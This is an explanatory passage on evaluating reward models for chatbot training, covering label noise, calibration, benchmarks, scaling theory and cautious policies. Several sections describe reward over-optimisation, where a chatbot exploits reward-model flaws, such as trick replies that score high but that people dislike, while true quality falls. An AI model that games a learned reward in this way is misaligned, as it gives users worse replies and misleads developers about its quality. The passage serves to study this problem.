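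The assumption that test questions resemble training questions holds if the developer sets aside a random sample of prompts for testing. It fails once the chatbot trains against the reward model, because the chatbot's replies change. But the held-out test doesn't depend on any of the assumptions about the model. If the developer finishes the reward model before looking at the test answers, the share of test questions it gets wrong is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on questions of that kind.

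### Reading held-out accuracy

Noise in the test labels lowers the measured accuracy. If raters flip 25% of answers at random, even a perfect model scores only 75%. A model that picks the better reply in 95% of pairs scores

0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 72.5%.

In general, if the measured accuracy is a and every question has flip rate e, the model picks the better reply in a share

q = (a − e)/(1 − 2e)

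of pairs. With 2,000 independent test pairs, the standard error of a 72.5% accuracy is √(0.725 × 0.275/2,000), or about one percentage point. The correction divides by 1 − 2e = 0.5, so the standard error of q is two points, and the 95% interval for q runs from about 91% to 99%.

The estimate of q is also sensitive to the flip rate e. If e were 23% instead of 25%, q would be 92%, and if e were 27%, q would be 99%. At 28%, q would exceed 100%, which would suggest that the estimate of e is too high.

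A bigger problem is that flip rates vary between questions, so the same held-out accuracy can come from a mediocre model or an almost perfect one. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the held-out answers of raters in the training data. If every question had the 16% flip rate implied by the raters' agreement, the models would have picked the better reply in 83% of pairs. But the raters' agreement fits equally well if they were evenly split on 54% of questions and unanimous on the rest. In that case, the models would have been right on nearly 99% of the questions that had a clear answer.

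Using more raters per test pair would make differences between models easier to see. If five raters judge each pair and each errs independently 25% of the time, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, so a perfect model scores about 90%. Adding raters wouldn't remove mistakes that they share.

### Checking the predicted probabilities

The sizes of score gaps affect the policy, so the developer should test them as well as the order of the scores. One way is to group the test pairs by the predicted probability that the higher-scoring reply wins. Among pairs with predictions near 90%, that reply should win about 90% of the time.

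Suppose the reward model predicts that the higher-scored reply will win 90% of the time, but it wins only 78% of 400 such pairs. The standard error is about two points, so the model is overconfident. A gap of 2.20 corresponds to 90% and a gap of 1.27 to 78%, so dividing all scores by 1.7 would correct this group. If the same factor works for the other groups, the developer can apply it everywhere without changing which reply the model prefers. In the policy's objective, dividing the scores by 1.7 has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.7, so leaving the scores uncorrected acts like setting the penalty too low.

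Repeating the check by topic and length can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall match, such as too much confidence about long replies and too little about short ones. Good probabilities mean only that the model predicts these raters' choices well, including any that reflect shared biases.

### Benchmarks for reward models

Public benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers replies that are known to be good. Malik and colleagues' benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five areas, the model must score one correct reply higher than three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The labels come from automatic checks, AI judges and manual review. They are probably much less noisy than single human preferences, so a benchmark score is not directly comparable with held-out accuracy on raters' answers.

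The sixth area, Ties, contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one and gives the correct answers similar scores. This area therefore tests the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy alone does not measure.

| Area (2025 results) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | LMUnit (Qwen 2.5 72B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge |
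|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

These results predate current chatbots, which may well be better judges. The best reward model in the table has only 8 billion parameters, so specialised training can make up for size. In maths, it scored the correct reply above all three wrong ones 77.6% of the time. Its accuracy on individual pairs must be higher, between 77.6% and 92.5%, depending on how many wrong replies outscored the correct one when it failed.

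Small score differences within an area could easily be due to chance. For example, the precise instructions area has only 160 prompts, so a score of 66.3% has a standard error of nearly four points.

### How much more data improves the chatbot

Aouad and colleagues ask how much the true quality of a chatbot's replies can improve when the reward model learns from M comparisons. In their theory, each reply has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of replies is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the chatbot can at best pick the highest-scoring of these. The highest of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, so the gain grows very slowly with M.

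The KL divergence K between the new policy and the old one imposes a second limit, σ√(2K). Together they give

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that one design achieves a gain of the same order by comparing every pair among √(2M) replies and picking the relevant one with the most wins. Bradley-Terry noise changes the constant but not the rate.

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. The formula also suggests that K, which measures how far to move the chatbot, should grow like ln M, so doubling the data justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

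To test the theory, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons described earlier. They either labeled the reply that the 70-billion-parameter model scored higher as the better one, or drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model with those scores, which altered 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 replies, used the trained model to pick the best of N, and scored its choice with the large model. The table shows how much of the variation in the gain each formula explained (R²).

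| Reward model | Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The experiment is strong evidence that gains grow roughly logarithmically, even with a third of the labels altered. It is weaker evidence that they follow √(ln M) rather than ln M, because the two fit almost equally well when labels are noisy. The smallest dataset had two prompts and the largest had 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more prompts.

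The theory also leaves out generalisation. It treats a reply that nobody compared as average, whereas the trained models had to judge thousands of new replies by generalising from others. The agreement between theory and experiment may therefore be partly a coincidence. Aouad and colleagues also chose N by looking at the large model's scores, so the gains are what a developer would get by knowing exactly when to stop. They didn't use human labels or train a chatbot.

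### What a policy needs from its reward model

A reward model that orders every reply correctly is enough for some improvement, even if its gaps are wrong. Nishimori and colleagues prove this for the policy π*, which multiplies the old probability of each reply by w(y) = e^(r(y)/β)/Z. The average true reward then changes by

Σ π_ref(y)·w(y)·r_true(y) − Σ π_ref(y)·r_true(y) = Cov(w, r_true),

where the covariance is over replies from the old policy. If r orders replies correctly, w is larger for better replies, so the covariance is positive. The theorem requires only that some replies are better than others and that the old policy could write any of them. It doesn't say how large the improvement is.

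To guarantee a correct order, Nishimori and colleagues assume that every possible pair of replies can appear in the training data. Real datasets cover a tiny part of what a chatbot could write, and high average accuracy doesn't make up for this. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model score it 5 points above all the others, although people would hate it. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such a reply, so the flaw lowers held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

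But if the chatbot writes 16 replies and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a flawed one 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 replies, it does so 63% of the time. Training has a similar effect. If the other replies all have the same score, the policy π* writes flawed replies 13% of the time with β = 1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.5.

Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it using a large reward model in place of people. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary of that work, true quality first rose in proportion to √K and then declined.

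### A cautious policy

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four replies in which the maximum-likelihood policy fails however much data there is. Each reply's score is a weighted sum of two features that matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between replies A and B and one is between B and C, so none includes D, the best reply.

| Reply | Features | True score | Fitted score if B beats C |
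|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | about 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.10 |

The comparisons of A with B give an accurate estimate of the second weight but no information about the first, because both replies have the same first feature. Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first weight. In that comparison, the rater wrongly prefers B with probability σ(−1), or 27%, where σ is the logistic function. When this happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the cap on the weights allows, and the policy picks A, which is one point worse than D. The average loss approaches 0.27 as n grows, and more comparisons of A with B do not reduce it.

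The cautious policy considers every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data and picks the reply whose lowest possible score is highest. A single answer provides little information about the first weight, so A's lowest possible score stays poor. D's lead over C depends only on the second weight, which the data estimates precisely, so D's lowest possible score approaches 0.1. With enough data, the cautious policy therefore picks D, even though no rater saw it. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's loss shrinks like 1/√n.

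The guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best reply. If D had a good feature that no comparison tested, a cautious policy might never choose D.

This calculation is impractical for a whole neural network, so developers use substitutes. One is the KL penalty, which keeps the chatbot near replies that it already writes. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a justification for this penalty, but it is an imperfect substitute because a chatbot may often write poems that no rater has compared. Developers can also train several reward models and trust a reply less when the models disagree, but this won't catch an error that all the models share.

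### Whether better reward models train better chatbots

A reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts how well it works much better when it is used only to select among a chatbot's replies than when the chatbot trains on its scores. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 replies to each prompt from seven test sets. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose.

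Malik and colleagues then trained a chatbot against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbot started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO had raised it to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 matched DPO's result about equally well. But some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped, because their developers had built them on a different version of the language model. Training the reward model on different prompts also hurt. They therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than the model itself.

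Some reward model errors matter much more than others during training, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some even help. Suppose a chatbot writes a mediocre reply worth 0.5 in 40% of cases, an excellent one worth 1 in 1%, and a worthless one in the rest. The average reward is 0.21. In the simplest version of the paper's model, training pushes up each reply at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That rate is 0.4 × 0.29 = 0.116 for the mediocre reply and 0.01 × 0.79, or about 0.008, for the excellent one, so the chatbot drifts towards the mediocre reply. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre reply at zero would remove this pull.

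They also prove that errors on rare replies have little effect, but for this to hold, the replies must be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. A flaw can therefore be harmless early in training and serious later. Their accuracy measures that account for these effects usually predicted the trained chatbot's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

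*R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write a verdict on two replies instead of computing a score. On the HelpSteer3 data, their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots they trained, while a measure that also checked the reasons behind the verdicts had a correlation of 0.95. However, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models serve individual users, also reports that its results agree more closely with those of trained chatbots than other benchmarks' results do.

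In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give the most direct evidence against choosing a reward model by its accuracy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for Reddit stories and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. At every size, the smaller judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than those that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the large judge gave higher ratings to the best stories from chatbots trained with the judges that answered immediately. In another test, a chatbot trained with a judge that was 79.2% accurate did better than one trained with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

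One of their runs also shows over-optimisation. With a reasoning judge, the chatbot's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by the end of training.

It is less clear that people would prefer the stories from the immediate-answer judges. The large judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories. A different AI judge preferred those stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with chance. In one setting, 94% of the highest-rated stories from a chatbot trained with an immediate-answer judge began with the same line, and the large judge still rated them highly. A developer can use benchmarks to rule out weak reward models, but choosing among the good ones probably requires training a chatbot briefly with each and asking people to compare the replies.
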